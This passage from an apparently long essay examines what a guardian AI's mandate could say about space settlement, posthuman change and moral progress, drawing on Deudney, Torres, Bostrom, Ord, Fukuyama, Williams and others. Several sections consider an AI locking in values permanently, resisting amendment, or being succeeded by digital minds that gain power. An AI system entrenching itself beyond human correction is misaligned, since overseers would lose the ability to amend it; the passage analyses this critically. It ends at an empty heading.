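The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues against space settlement in *Dark Skies* (2020). According to The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, a reply to the book, he concludes that settlement is so likely to exterminate humanity or do other serious harm that people should not attempt it, or should at least wait several centuries while they improve their habits. He reaches this conclusion by applying geopolitics, the study of how states compete for territory, to space.

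Deudney counts six threats that expansion into space makes worse. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* lists "natural threat amplification", "restraint reversal" and "hierarchy enablement" among them. The first arises because anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. The second is that rival powers in space may abandon limits on weapons that they accepted on Earth. The third is that whoever controlled the space around Earth could impose a tyranny on everyone below. *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney* reports a further danger, that nobody on Earth could stop a distant colony from developing an unfriendly AI.

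Deudney also suggests that humans may see no aliens because the expansionist ones killed themselves and the prudent ones stayed at home. This is weak evidence, since other explanations fit the absence of visible aliens equally well. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, points out that if settling another star is so hard that each colony founds, on average, less than one new colony, life stays confined to a tiny part of the universe even without a catastrophe.

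Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2023) objects that Deudney gives little support for his prediction that his own policies would turn out better. The objection matters because people who stay on Earth keep most of their weapons and quarrels. A guardian weakens the case for confinement because signals cross the Solar System in minutes or hours, so it could watch every asteroid tug and Martian laboratory nearly as well as it watched activity on Earth. Deudney's fear of tyranny also applies to the guardian itself.

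The philosopher Phil Torres (now Émile P. Torres) drew on Deudney's work before the book came out and extended the argument to the stars. In an article for Nautilus in 2018, Torres argued roughly as follows:

1. Settlers on different worlds will diverge through evolution, technological modification and culture, until they are separate species that barely understand one another.
2. They will therefore lack trust. Each side's defences will look like preparations for attack, and the others will arm in response, even if everyone wants peace. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.
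3. On Earth, people escape the dilemma by setting up a government with a monopoly on force, which Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan. Space is too large for any government to respond in time.
4. Deterrence will fail as well. Among billions of species, a victim may not know who attacked, and a powerful enough first strike leaves nobody to retaliate. Striking first can then be rational even for a species that means no harm.

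Torres concludes in a journal article that "every second of delayed colonization" is immensely desirable. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes this line.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He argues that aggression is a product of natural selection, and that beings who design their own minds will probably leave it behind. But the security dilemma can arise from fear alone. His points about logistics are stronger. An attacker has to cross light-years with whatever it can carry, while the defenders can draw on a whole planetary system and destroy anything worth stealing if they start to lose. Billions of undefended stars would be easier to exploit. This makes wars of plunder unlikely, but a species that attacks out of fear does not need to capture anything.

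Ćirković also accuses Torres of treating all settlement alike. Communication delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System are trivial, and delays of years or decades between neighbouring stars are comparable to those ancient empires coped with. Torres's picture starts to apply only at distances of thousands of light-years or more. If this is right, the difficulty of policing distant colonies could justify a limit on settlement somewhere beyond the nearest stars, but would hardly justify keeping humanity on Earth.

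Ćirković's most serious charge is that Torres's argument is really about diversity. People who stayed on Earth could also redesign their bodies and minds until they no longer understood one another, and their weapons could easily reach one another. Anyone who would confine humanity to Earth to prevent divergence should also want to suppress divergence there, which Ćirković finds repugnant. A guardian AI that accepted Torres's reasoning would therefore have reason to restrict how people change themselves, as well as ban them from leaving Earth.

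### The safest number of worlds

Settling space can also protect humanity. Bostrom (2013) notes that once many self-sustaining colonies exist, no disaster confined to one planet can kill everyone. That covers asteroids and supervolcanoes, and probably nuclear war. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), the forum writer JordanStone accepts this but worries about disasters that spread. Someone might release self-replicating machines that travel from star to star and destroy any life they find, or trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a more stable state that would expand at the speed of light and tear all matter apart. JordanStone guesses that the machines, if released, would have a 75 per cent chance of ending a galactic civilisation, and that vacuum decay has a 50 per cent chance of being physically possible.

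Ćirković dismisses galaxy-destroying weapons because scattering the Milky Way's stars would take more energy than 3,000 Suns would release if their mass were converted entirely to energy. This objection does not apply to self-replicating machines, which would gather energy as they went and would only have to kill the galaxy's inhabitants. Nor does it apply to vacuum decay, although Ćirković considers the idea that space is unstable pure speculation.

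The two kinds of disaster pull in opposite directions as the number of worlds grows. Let *q* be the chance per century that a purely local disaster kills everyone on a given world, and *s* the chance that a given world starts a disaster that kills everyone everywhere. If the worlds are independent and the risks are small, the chance of extinction with *n* worlds is roughly

*q*ⁿ + *ns*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *q* is 1 per cent and *s* is 0.001 per cent. (The last row uses the exact formula for spreading disasters, because the approximation no longer holds.)

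| Worlds | Risk from local disasters | Risk from spreading disasters | Total per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.001% | 1.001% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.002% | 0.012% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.003% | 0.0031% |
| 10 | Negligible | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | Negligible | 1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | Negligible | 63% | 63% |

A guardian told to minimise extinction risk would allow two colonies and forbid a third. The second world reduces the total risk only if *q* is larger than *s*, to a close approximation. A backup helps less the safer Earth is, so a guardian that had cut the local risk to below 0.001 per cent would have a reason to forbid even one colony.

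Much depends on *s*, which nobody can estimate. JordanStone argues that if there is any constant chance of a galaxy-wide disaster, however small, one becomes almost certain given enough time and enough independent actors. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument also applies to a single planet, and it assumes that defences never improve.

### What confinement would forgo

Bostrom's 2013 paper estimates how many people could live if humanity avoided an existential catastrophe. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustainably support a billion people, there could be 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. For the reachable universe, he gives a lower bound of 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or about 10³² such lives. On these figures, a guardian that permanently confined people to Earth would leave humanity with only about one in 10¹⁶ of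 the lives it could have had. If future minds can run on computers, Bostrom's lower bound rises to 10⁵² lives, and Earth's share falls to one in 10³⁶.

These are estimates of what resources could support, not forecasts. The figures for Earth and the universe both assume that people survive long enough to use those resources. Even if the figure for the universe were a million times smaller, Earth would account for only one part in ten billion, so the conclusion does not depend on precise astronomy.

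This argument does depend on adding up the value of lives without limit. If 10³² lives are 10¹⁶ times as valuable as 10¹⁶ lives, then a one-in-10¹⁶ chance of filling the reachable universe is worth as much as a guaranteed billion years of good life on Earth. A guardian that maximised the expected total would accept almost certain extinction if the chance of filling the universe were slightly better than one in 10¹⁶. Some utilitarians would agree, but for most people this is probably a better reason to doubt that value adds up without limit than to take the gamble.

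Permanently confining humanity to Earth could defeat even a mandate that protects only survival. Torres acknowledges that the ageing Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. A guardian that never let anyone leave would then fail to prevent human extinction, unless it could move or shield the planet.

### Delay and prohibition

A ten-thousand-year ban on leaving Earth is very different from a permanent one. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once, and every second of delay in settling it would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

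Yet Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care about safety far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

The physics of an expanding universe supports him. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how much of space a civilisation starting from Earth could ever affect. The limit is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light-years that contains about 20 billion galaxies. Because space is expanding at an accelerating rate, galaxies near the edge keep slipping out of reach, about three of them a year. But that is only one part in five billion of the total. The losses build up slowly:

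| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | About 0.02% |
| 10 million years | About 0.2% |
| 100 million years | About 2% |
| 1 billion years | About 20% |
| 10 billion years | About 80% |
| 150 billion years | All but the 55 galaxies of the Local Group |

On these figures, Bostrom's estimate is conservative if value is proportional to the number of galaxies. Raising the chance of success from 98 to 99 per cent would justify waiting about 50 million years, and raising it from 50 to 51 per cent would justify nearly 100 million. In *The Precipice*, Ord rejects "a grand strategy of haste". His calculation assumes that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts.

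The speed of the ships matters much more than the date of departure. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a civilisation limited to a tenth of the speed of light can reach a thousandth as much matter as one that travels at nearly the speed of light. If a guardian allowed settlement at once but held ships to the lower speed, humanity would lose 99.9 per cent of the reachable universe, compared with 0.2 per cent if it waited ten million years for better engines.

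Fast space settlement may be feasible. In "Eternity in six hours" (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued that self-replicating machines could dismantle Mercury and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. About six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to launch probes towards every galaxy within reach. The plan relies heavily on these machines, and no one has built anything like them. But if the idea is roughly right, humanity would lose little by preparing carefully, since the launch would take almost no time. A guardian that wanted to prevent expansion would have to control the machines before anyone launched the probes, because probes travelling close to the speed of light would be practically impossible to catch.

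The small losses from delay add up if a guardian repeatedly chooses to wait. Waiting a century loses two parts in 100 million of the reachable galaxies, so another century's wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of failure by as little as two millionths of a percentage point. A guardian that judged each century separately could postpone settlement for a billion years through ten million reasonable decisions and lose a fifth of the galaxies. The people who write the mandate need to decide how long a pause should last, and they can't do so from the small yearly loss alone.

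### If extra lives matter less, or might be bad

Like a freeze on technology, confinement to Earth does very little harm on the narrow person-affecting view, because the settlers it prevents would never exist to be harmed. It could matter more if people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the resources of other stars themselves. In 2003 Bostrom thought it unwise to put the probability of this below 1 per cent, and if he was right, speed matters as well as safety. A guardian that cured ageing but banned space settlement would let these people live long enough to enjoy those resources while denying them access.

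If extra lives add value only up to a limit, and the 10¹⁶ lives available on Earth come close to it, the loss would also be smaller. Neither view makes confinement harmless, because people kept on Earth against their will would have a complaint however many lives the universe could hold. Under a world government, leaving Earth may be the only way to escape rules one cannot change, and a community that leaves can try arrangements that the majority at home would never accept. Ćirković regards the freedom to diversify as a right, so that suppressing it would be wrong regardless of the number of lives at stake. His view may be too strong if one group's experiment could kill everyone, but it explains why even someone who gives no weight to 10³² hypothetical people would count confinement as a loss.

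A more serious worry is that expansion would multiply suffering. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* warns that total suffering could grow by a huge factor if a future with space settlement goes wrong, or merely fails to go well enough. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, also from the Center, gives the spread of wild animals as one example. Settlers who established ecosystems on new planets would also bring hunger, parasites and predation.

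Expanding into space would multiply misery as well as happiness by the same enormous ratio that makes confinement look catastrophic. Suppose that of every 100 settled worlds, 99 are happy and one is as miserable as the others are happy. Someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally will want as many worlds as possible. Someone who gives suffering more than 99 times as much weight will want none, and adding more worlds will make both people more certain of their view.

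Torres raises a similar worry about simulated minds in agony. Ćirković replies that Torres leaves out the happiness that might outweigh that suffering. He adds that wild animals will go on suffering on Earth if people stay there, and that aliens may settle the galaxy if humans do not, perhaps with less concern for suffering. The point about happiness will not persuade anyone who thinks that happiness cannot compensate for extreme suffering. Nobody knows whether aliens exist within reach, and his point about them matters only if they do.

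### Rules between a ban and free settlement

A guardian could send a copy of itself with every ship. Torres thinks a government could not keep order among the stars because its commands would arrive too late. A copy in each colony could act without waiting for commands. JordanStone considers a similar set of superintelligences that act independently but are coordinated closely enough to observe a whole galaxy. If the copies work as designed, each colony is about as safe as Earth, and the main reason for confinement disappears. In the formula above, *s* falls and the safest number of worlds rises.

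The drawback is that every copy of the guardian would carry any fault in its mandate. Suppose the guardian's makers had forbidden some branch of medicine by mistake. On Earth, they could at least try to persuade it to accept an amendment. Once copies had left for other galaxies, a correction would take millions of years to reach even the nearest, and some could be beyond the reach of any signal by the time it was sent. Colonies would also receive each amendment at different times, so neighbouring worlds could live under different versions of the law for thousands of years. This is a good reason to test a mandate for a long time on one planet before exporting it.

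Settlement could instead wait until people had agreed on rules. Crawford, in *Space, World Government, and a ‘Vast Future’*, is convinced that space exploration and world government will both be crucial to humanity's future. Pope, in *Ends of History and Future Histories in the Longue Durée*, discusses a plural future under a few hard rules, such as bans on interstellar war and runaway colonisation. A libertarian might call this permanent tyranny, but Pope answers that a selfish few should not be free to close off fruitful lives for astronomically many others. Some limits on expansion could leave more for everyone. Bostrom's 2013 paper describes a race for the stars in which competing replicators burn up cosmic resources merely to beat one another. A rule that prevented such a race would protect humanity's potential.

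Ord suggests that people would need common rules mainly in the early period of settlement. For about 150 billion years, groups of galaxies will remain close enough to influence one another, so a war or an ideology could spread between them. After that, each group will be permanently cut off. Disasters could no longer spread between groups, so each settlement could safely have much more liberty. But a mandate that makes settlement conditional on agreement must specify how much agreement is enough. If it requires unanimity, one government can keep everyone on Earth by refusing.

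A third possibility is to limit how far people may go. At Bostrom's ten billion people per star, a zone of a hundred nearby stars could hold a trillion people, a thousand times his estimate for Earth. Messages would take years or decades to cross the zone, which may be tolerable for a patient guardian. For someone who counts only the number of lives, this limit is almost as bad as confinement to Earth, since the Virgo Supercluster alone could hold a hundred billion times as many people. But it secures much of what matters to someone who values backup worlds, variety and the chance to emigrate, and the boundary could move outwards as people learned more.

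*Governments might prefer bringing resources back*, a forum post, describes a way to use more distant stars without settling them. Its premise is that a government in the Solar System could not rule colonies beyond the closest few stars, so that government may prefer to send missions that gather resources and return. A guardian could use such missions to collect energy and materials from outside the zone without creating independent societies there. But the missions would need machines able to act alone for decades or longer, and machines that can mine a distant system without supervision could probably also build weapons there.

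## Preserving the human form or permitting posthuman change

Suppose settlers around another star changed until they could no longer have children with people from Earth. A guardian AI told to protect humanity would have to decide whether the settlers still counted as human. The same problem arises on Earth if people use genetic engineering, brain implants or other technology to become posthuman, with capacities far beyond those of anyone alive today.

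### Four meanings of "humanity"

"Humanity" can refer to a biological species, a line of descent, the people now alive, or whatever is valuable in them. People who write about extinction seldom need to choose among these meanings, because a plague that killed everyone would destroy all four. A guardian's makers do need to choose, because a guardian could protect humanity in one sense while destroying it in another.

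| Meaning | The guardian fails if | It could still allow |
|---|---|---|
| The species *Homo sapiens* | The species dies out or turns into another | The death of most people, if enough survive to breed |
| The lineage | Everyone dies without descendants | Descendants with nothing that people today would value |
| People now alive | It needlessly lets any of them die | The end of humanity once the last of them has died |
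| What is valuable in people | Love, reason and similar qualities disappear | The replacement of everyone by machines that have these qualities |

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", because he sees no reason to think that what people have reason to value is limited to one biological species. He argues that humans changing so much that they no longer counted as *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. He adds that permanently ruling out any such transformation "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". A guardian AI that preserved the human form for ever could therefore cause the kind of loss it is meant to prevent.

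His definition would be dangerous as a guardian's only mandate, because a guardian built on Earth is itself Earth-originating intelligent life and could keep "humanity" in existence merely by surviving. Bostrom's account of existential catastrophe avoids this problem because it also covers the loss of potential for desirable development, and he says that intelligence alone is not enough to realise that potential. But to apply this account, the guardian would need to know which developments are desirable, and people disagree about that more than they do about biology.

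### The case for preserving the human form

The best-known political argument for preservation comes from the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. Fukuyama (2002), in *Our Posthuman Future*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Equal rights rest on the fact that people everywhere share a common nature.
2. Societies extended rights to women and to people of every race as they realised that nobody is born with a natural claim to rule others.
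3. Genetic enhancement could create differences that do support such a claim. Elites would buy it first, and their descendants would inherit the advantages.
4. Enhancement could therefore destroy the basis of equal rights.

Fukuyama fears that biotechnology could create people born to rule and others born to serve. Thomas Jefferson had denied that nature made any such division, writing that some people were not born with saddles on their backs and others "booted and spurred" to ride them. Fukuyama would regulate biotechnology to allow the treatment of disease but prohibit redesigning the species.

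Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, adds that good and bad traits are connected. He thinks that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love, and that people without aggression could not defend themselves. If so, a guardian that removed aggression to make the world safer might also remove good traits connected to it. This is a reason for caution about large changes to temperament, but it has little bearing on improving memory or strengthening the immune system.

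The legal scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) went further and drafted a treaty. Their "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species", proposed in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, would require states to prohibit anyone from starting a pregnancy with an embryo whose genes had been intentionally altered in an inheritable way. The draft has no exception for preventing disease. The three regard membership of the species as central to human rights, and they believe that a new species could easily lead to genocide or slavery, whichever side attacked first. They want a body that represents everyone on the planet to make any decision to alter the species, with the burden of proof on those who favour the change.

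Many countries already have part of this ban. According to the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), more than 50 nations restrict heritable editing, including 29 that have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on biomedicine. Legislatures can repeal such laws, but a guardian might enforce its ban for ever. Annas and colleagues concede that cloning could save humanity if a catastrophe left everyone sterile. In that case, a guardian with an absolute ban on cloning, meant to preserve the species, would have to let it die out.

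The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas is more concerned with the modified person than with society. According to Herissone-Kelly's *Habermas, Human Agency, and Human Genetic Enhancement*, he claims that people can see themselves as authors of their own lives only if their nature has "grown" rather than been made, and that people designed by others cannot take part as equals in a community of moral agents.

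Herissone-Kelly reports two objections to the claim about authorship. The philosopher John Harris points out that parents and teachers shape all children without destroying their autonomy. Michael Sandel, who also opposes enhancement, replies that nobody chooses their own genes, so a parent who chooses them takes no choice away from the child. A review in Metapsychology, *The Future of Human Nature*, adds that the genome is one developmental resource among many, so selecting genes doesn't determine anyone's life story.

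Habermas's argument also does not cover adults who modify themselves, though Herissone-Kelly tries to extend it to them. He feels that if he had his genes altered so that he could run a four-minute mile, the running would no longer be fully his own, and much of the point of such a run is to be the one who does it. That may be right about sport, but it is much less convincing about a doctor who enhances her memory to make fewer mistakes, since she mainly wants her patients to recover. A guardian that kept everyone's form unchanged would also decide from outside what people could become, which is close to what Habermas fears from parents.

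In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement. Instead of appealing to rights, he argues that much of what people rightly value is valuable to them as humans. Someone who became vastly more intelligent might lose interest in her friends, her marriage and the music she loved. The posthuman might be content, but the person who chose the change would have lost most of what she cared about. This could be an excellent reason to decline radical enhancement, but it is a weaker reason to stop other people from choosing it, especially people who care more about understanding physics than about staying as they are.

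### The case for permitting change

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) replies to several of these writers by distinguishing two senses of dignity. The first is a moral status that entitles its holder to basic respect. Western societies have extended this status to women, to men without property and to people of every race without taking it from anyone else, and Bostrom sees no reason why they could not extend it to posthumans. The second is a kind of excellence, which people have to very different degrees. Posthumans might have less of it, or more of it than anyone alive today.

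Allen Buchanan challenges Fukuyama's first premise more directly in "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009), arguing that equal moral status depends on a threshold. Anyone who can act on reasons and answer for their conduct meets it, and being much better at this does not earn a higher status. People could then have equal rights despite very large differences in ability. Such a threshold doesn't easily explain the rights of newborn babies, whereas species membership does. But even if being human is enough for full rights, it may not be necessary.

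Critics of enhancement often cite Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose inhabitants are drugged, contented and shallow. Bostrom observes that these people are not posthuman; their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them and conditioned them not to want independence. He concludes that the best defence against such a world is to let individuals decide for themselves about enhancement, and to restrict them only when they harm others. A guardian AI that kept everyone within fixed limits and raised them to like it would resemble Huxley's rulers more than a clinic that sold memory enhancements would.

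The posthuman change that both sides are debating may be biologically impossible. The New Atlantis' *Human Nature is Here to Stay* argues that evolved bodies, brains and desires resist technological manipulation. That would make a ban less urgent, but a guardian might be in charge for thousands of years, and today's limits are poor evidence of what people could do by the end of that time.

### The reversal test

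People may favour the present human form because it is the present one. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes evidence that this kind of bias is common. Researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable service and one with cheaper, less reliable service, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the first group, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep their own service and 5.7 per cent chose the other group's. In the second, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep their own and 5.8 per cent chose the first group's.

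The reversal test is a way to detect this bias. Applied to a guardian that would hold human intelligence at its present level, it goes like this:

1. Ask whether a safe increase in intelligence would have bad consequences overall. Suppose the guardian's makers say yes.
2. Ask whether a decrease would also be bad. They will almost certainly say yes again.
3. They are now committed to the view that present intelligence is at a local optimum, a level from which a small change in either direction makes things worse.
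4. Very few of the possible levels are local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were. The makers need to explain it.
5. If they cannot, they have reason to suspect that they prefer the present level only because it is familiar.

A guardian that permanently kept human traits at their present level would need an especially good explanation of why that level is best, because it would have to remain best however the world changed. A taste for sugar, for example, helped people survive when food was scarce but now makes many people ill.

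Bostrom and Ord also propose a "double reversal test". In their example, a poison enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists offer a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would add more poison to the water to prevent this. If the increase is welcome then, it is hard to see why the same therapy would have been bad without the poison.

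A guardian mandated to keep intelligence at its original level would permit the therapy, but would then have to damage people's brains when the water cleared. A guardian mandated to prevent artificial changes to human nature would ban the therapy and leave everyone impaired. The gridworld research involved a similar choice between preserving the starting state and preserving the default course of events.

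Defenders of the present human form can answer the test in several ways. Evolution may already have found the best value for some traits, such as the size of the heart relative to the body. The change may cost more than it is worth, as it would if everyone became four inches taller and needed new clothes, doors and cars. Some opponents of enhancement pass the test. Sandel, for example, seems to think that parents already have too much control over their children, so he would welcome a change in the opposite direction. The test also compares only consequences, so it cannot refute someone who thinks that designing a child is wrong in itself.

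Risk is the most relevant reason for a guardian to preserve the human form, since some mistakes could not be undone. Bostrom and Ord reply that cleverer people would be better at dealing with pandemics and other threats. That reply is much weaker if a guardian already deals with them. But enhancement could also bring benefits that no one can foresee. If a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained ancestors of humans, had been deciding whether to become more intelligent, it could not have foreseen literature or music.

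The test is also less conclusive about very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote, because a wide range of parameter values is more likely to contain an optimum. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful over a narrower range than they claim, and that opponents can meet the burden of proof in a way they missed. The test is therefore a strong argument against a guardian that forbids slightly better memories, but a much weaker one against a guardian that forbids people to become posthuman in a single step.

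### Hard cases

A guardian could follow either a preservation rule, which forbids inheritable changes to human nature, or a permission rule, which allows any change that doesn't harm others.

Spinal muscular atrophy results from a defect in a gene called SMN1. *Heritable human genome editing* explains that doctors can supply working copies of the gene to a patient's nerve cells, or could in principle correct it in sperm before fertilisation. The permission rule allows both if they are safe. The treaty that Annas and colleagues drafted would forbid the correction in sperm, even though it would only make the child more like most people, who already have a working copy. Fukuyama's distinction between therapy and redesign handles this case better, so a preservation rule should at least have an exception for disease. The guardian would then have to decide what counts as a disease, including whether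 ageing does.

In one hypothetical case, a surgeon replaces all of a woman's neurons, one at a time, with artificial ones that behave identically. A ban on inheritable change doesn't apply, since the operation doesn't involve her genes, and the permission rule allows it if she consents. But if artificial neurons do not produce conscious experience, she has slowly died, and nobody could tell from her behaviour. A guardian charged with protecting people now alive would have a reason to forbid the operation until someone settled the question, which may never happen. It could instead let informed adults take the risk while making sure that a large biological population remained, so that a mistake would kill some people without ending all human experience.

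If a generation is 25 years, 10,000 years is 400 generations. Suppose that each one raises the average of some trait by a hundredth of a standard deviation, too little for anyone to notice. By the end, the average has risen by four standard deviations, a level that only about one person in 30,000 reaches today. The permission rule allows every step. Bostrom and Ord describe a similar sequence, in which people respond to each of a series of poisonings with a compensating therapy, and ask at which point anyone ought to have stopped. Fukuyama would answer that part of the danger is that each small step seems reasonable.

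But his own argument may not apply to this case. Engelsberg Ideas' *Why human agency matters* quotes his wish to protect "either the unity or the continuity of human nature". Equal rights seem to need unity, meaning likeness among people who live at the same time. If everyone changes together, unity survives and only continuity is lost. Preserving continuity would also take more than a ban on technology, because evolution changes people too. The ability to digest milk as an adult, for example, spread widely within roughly the last 10,000 years. To keep the species exactly as it is, a guardian would eventually have to control who had children with whom.

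The permission rule is least clear when parents choose for a future child, who cannot consent. Bostrom argues that better health, intelligence and self-control open more paths in life than they close, and that descendants who disliked their enhancements would have the technology to reverse them. This argument holds for a good memory but not for every trait. Fukuyama, in *Bringing Human Nature Back In*, asks whether people want the power to make human beings more servile, and a child designed to be obedient might never want to reverse that trait. A guardian could let parents widen a child's options but not narrow them. It could also keep the means of reversal available, since Bostrom's reply fails without them.

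**Artificial minds as successors.** Bostrom would extend moral recognition to all who need it, "flesh or silicon". But deserving rights does not make a machine an acceptable replacement for everyone else. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that succession to digital minds or augmented humans is inevitable. He said that no authority speaks for humanity, and that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and then reach superintelligence. In time, he argued, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. He suggested that people could choose to see these minds as their offspring and be proud of them.

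A guardian could prevent the succession, so the first step of Sutton's argument would no longer hold. Whether it should prevent the succession depends on which meaning of humanity it protects. Under the species reading, it must always do so. If it protects only what is valuable in people, it might have to hand over the world to machines that had more of those qualities, whatever living people wanted. A mandate that combined the readings could let artificial minds exist and flourish but forbid killing or displacing existing people to make room for them. The guardian would also need evidence that the new minds were conscious, for the same reason as with the artificial neurons.

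### Living side by side

Humanity might not have to choose one form. Modified and unmodified people could share the world under guarantees that neither group may kill, enslave or dispossess the other. Bostrom thinks ordinary institutions could manage this. Laws already protect weak people from strong ones, and the tallest 90 per cent of the population could in principle enslave the shortest tenth but show no sign of doing so. He also expects a continuous range of differently enhanced people, with no clear line dividing them into two sides.

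These comparisons involve small gaps in power. A few police officers can restrain even the strongest person alive, so the law does not depend on his goodwill. Gaps between modified and unmodified people could grow much larger. If the modified group's economy grew one percentage point a year faster, its size relative to the other group's would increase about 145 times in 500 years and 21,000 times in a thousand. By then its members could break the guarantee whenever they liked, and unmodified people would depend on their goodwill. Bostrom himself makes an exception for a being powerful enough to take over the planet, and says its creator would have to make sure that it had humane inclinations.

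Unmodified people could also lose out without violence, because they might be unable to afford land or find work. Fukuyama asks whether anyone can hold back once some people move ahead, and a guarantee that left people free to stay unmodified but poor would not answer his concern. The guarantee would also have to reserve resources for them and let their children join the modified group if they wished. Otherwise, their territory could come to resemble the zoo in Tegmark's scenario.

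A guardian would have an advantage over ordinary law because it could enforce all this, but only while it remained more powerful than the posthumans. As with Goertzel's Nanny, keeping that lead could mean limiting how powerful people could become. That limit would be much looser than a ban on changing the human form, though, and people might need thousands of years to reach it.

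## Moral change and the enforced long reflection

In 1861 the US Congress, hoping to prevent a civil war, passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and ruled out any later amendment on the matter. Too few states ratified it for it to take effect, but a guardian AI ordered to keep the peace on those terms could have enforced them for ever.

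*The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams 2015) argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been wrong. Williams thinks people today are probably making moral mistakes on a similar scale. If so, a guardian that locked in today's morality would make those mistakes permanent.

### Wrongs that a society does not see

Williams calls wrongdoing a moral catastrophe if it is serious and large in scale, and if many people share responsibility for it. The harm must be closer to death or slavery than to insult, and responsibility must extend well beyond the worst offenders. For example, Americans who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced shared responsibility for slavery.

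His inductive argument that such a catastrophe is under way starts from history. Almost every past society committed grave wrongs, and many of the people responsible sincerely believed they were doing right. The Romans congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams's own parents grew up when racial segregation was normal. If present values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious, and he doubts it is so special.

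His disjunctive argument is that a society can go wrong in many ways. It could be badly mistaken about abortion, farm animals, prisons, world poverty or its duties to future generations, and on several of these issues it could err in either direction. If people are 95 per cent confident that they are right about each of 15 independent issues, they should be only about 46 per cent confident (0.95¹⁵) that they are right about all of them.

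Both arguments assume that moral beliefs can be mistaken, and Williams says he is writing mainly for people who accept this. The inductive argument also relies on judging earlier societies by present values. Any society would judge its ancestors deficient by its own standards, whether or not morality had improved. The disjunctive argument avoids that problem, but nobody can measure its probabilities. With 99 per cent confidence on each issue, the chance of being right about everything rises to 86 per cent, which would still leave a 14 per cent chance of making a moral catastrophe permanent.

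Williams has in mind wrongs with roughly a million victims a year. Such a wrong would have a hundred million victims if people corrected it after a century, but a trillion if a guardian kept it in place for a million years.

A cautious guardian might try to prevent wrongdoing by limiting what people do. Williams considers a policy of having as little impact on the world as possible, but rejects it because some of the wrongs people don't notice may be failures to help, which inactivity would prolong. People who lived so narrowly would also learn nothing, so their children would be as ignorant as they were. He recommends faster intellectual progress and a society rich and flexible enough to change course once it finds its mistake.

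Much of that progress would have to be scientific. In one of his examples, people can stop harming dolphins only if they learn that killing self-aware beings is wrong, that dolphins are self-aware, that certain nets kill them, and how to feed people without those nets. A guardian that froze technology would therefore slow moral progress too, even if it placed no limits on philosophers.

### How AI could make values last

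MacAskill uses "value lock-in" to mean an event after which one set of values persists for an extremely long time. In *What We Owe the Future*, he asks how to build a society "such that, over time, our moral views improve", a line that Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* quotes with approval. Lock-in would stop that improvement. *Beyond Existential Risk* extends the worry to institutions and the distribution of power, which can also become permanent without human extinction.

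Values have always drifted in the past because people die, and their successors reinterpret what they inherit. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could end this drift. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Digital storage with error correction can preserve a detailed description of a set of values indefinitely, with no loss of information.
2. AI systems could be built to pursue those values faithfully, and other systems could check them and restore any that had drifted.
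3. If most of the world's economic and military power stood behind such an institution, nobody on Earth could overthrow it.
4. It could therefore last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

This claim concerns technical feasibility, and it depends on solving the problem of making AI pursue a goal reliably. If a guardian works as designed, that problem has already been solved, and the guardian has the necessary power by definition. *What is lock in* compares several definitions, including one from Riedel that fits this case closely. Under that definition, an AI's values are locked in if it alone makes the decisions at the highest level and its values never change.

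A guardian could lock in moral beliefs without being told to. Suppose its makers tell it to prevent serious threats to social stability, and people later conclude that eating meat is seriously wrong. Williams uses the example of giving up meat to show how disruptive moral reform can be. Half a million American meat-processing workers would have to retrain, farmers would have to plant different crops, and every restaurant would need a new menu. A guardian that counted such upheaval as a danger could block the reform without holding any moral view about animals.

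### The long reflection

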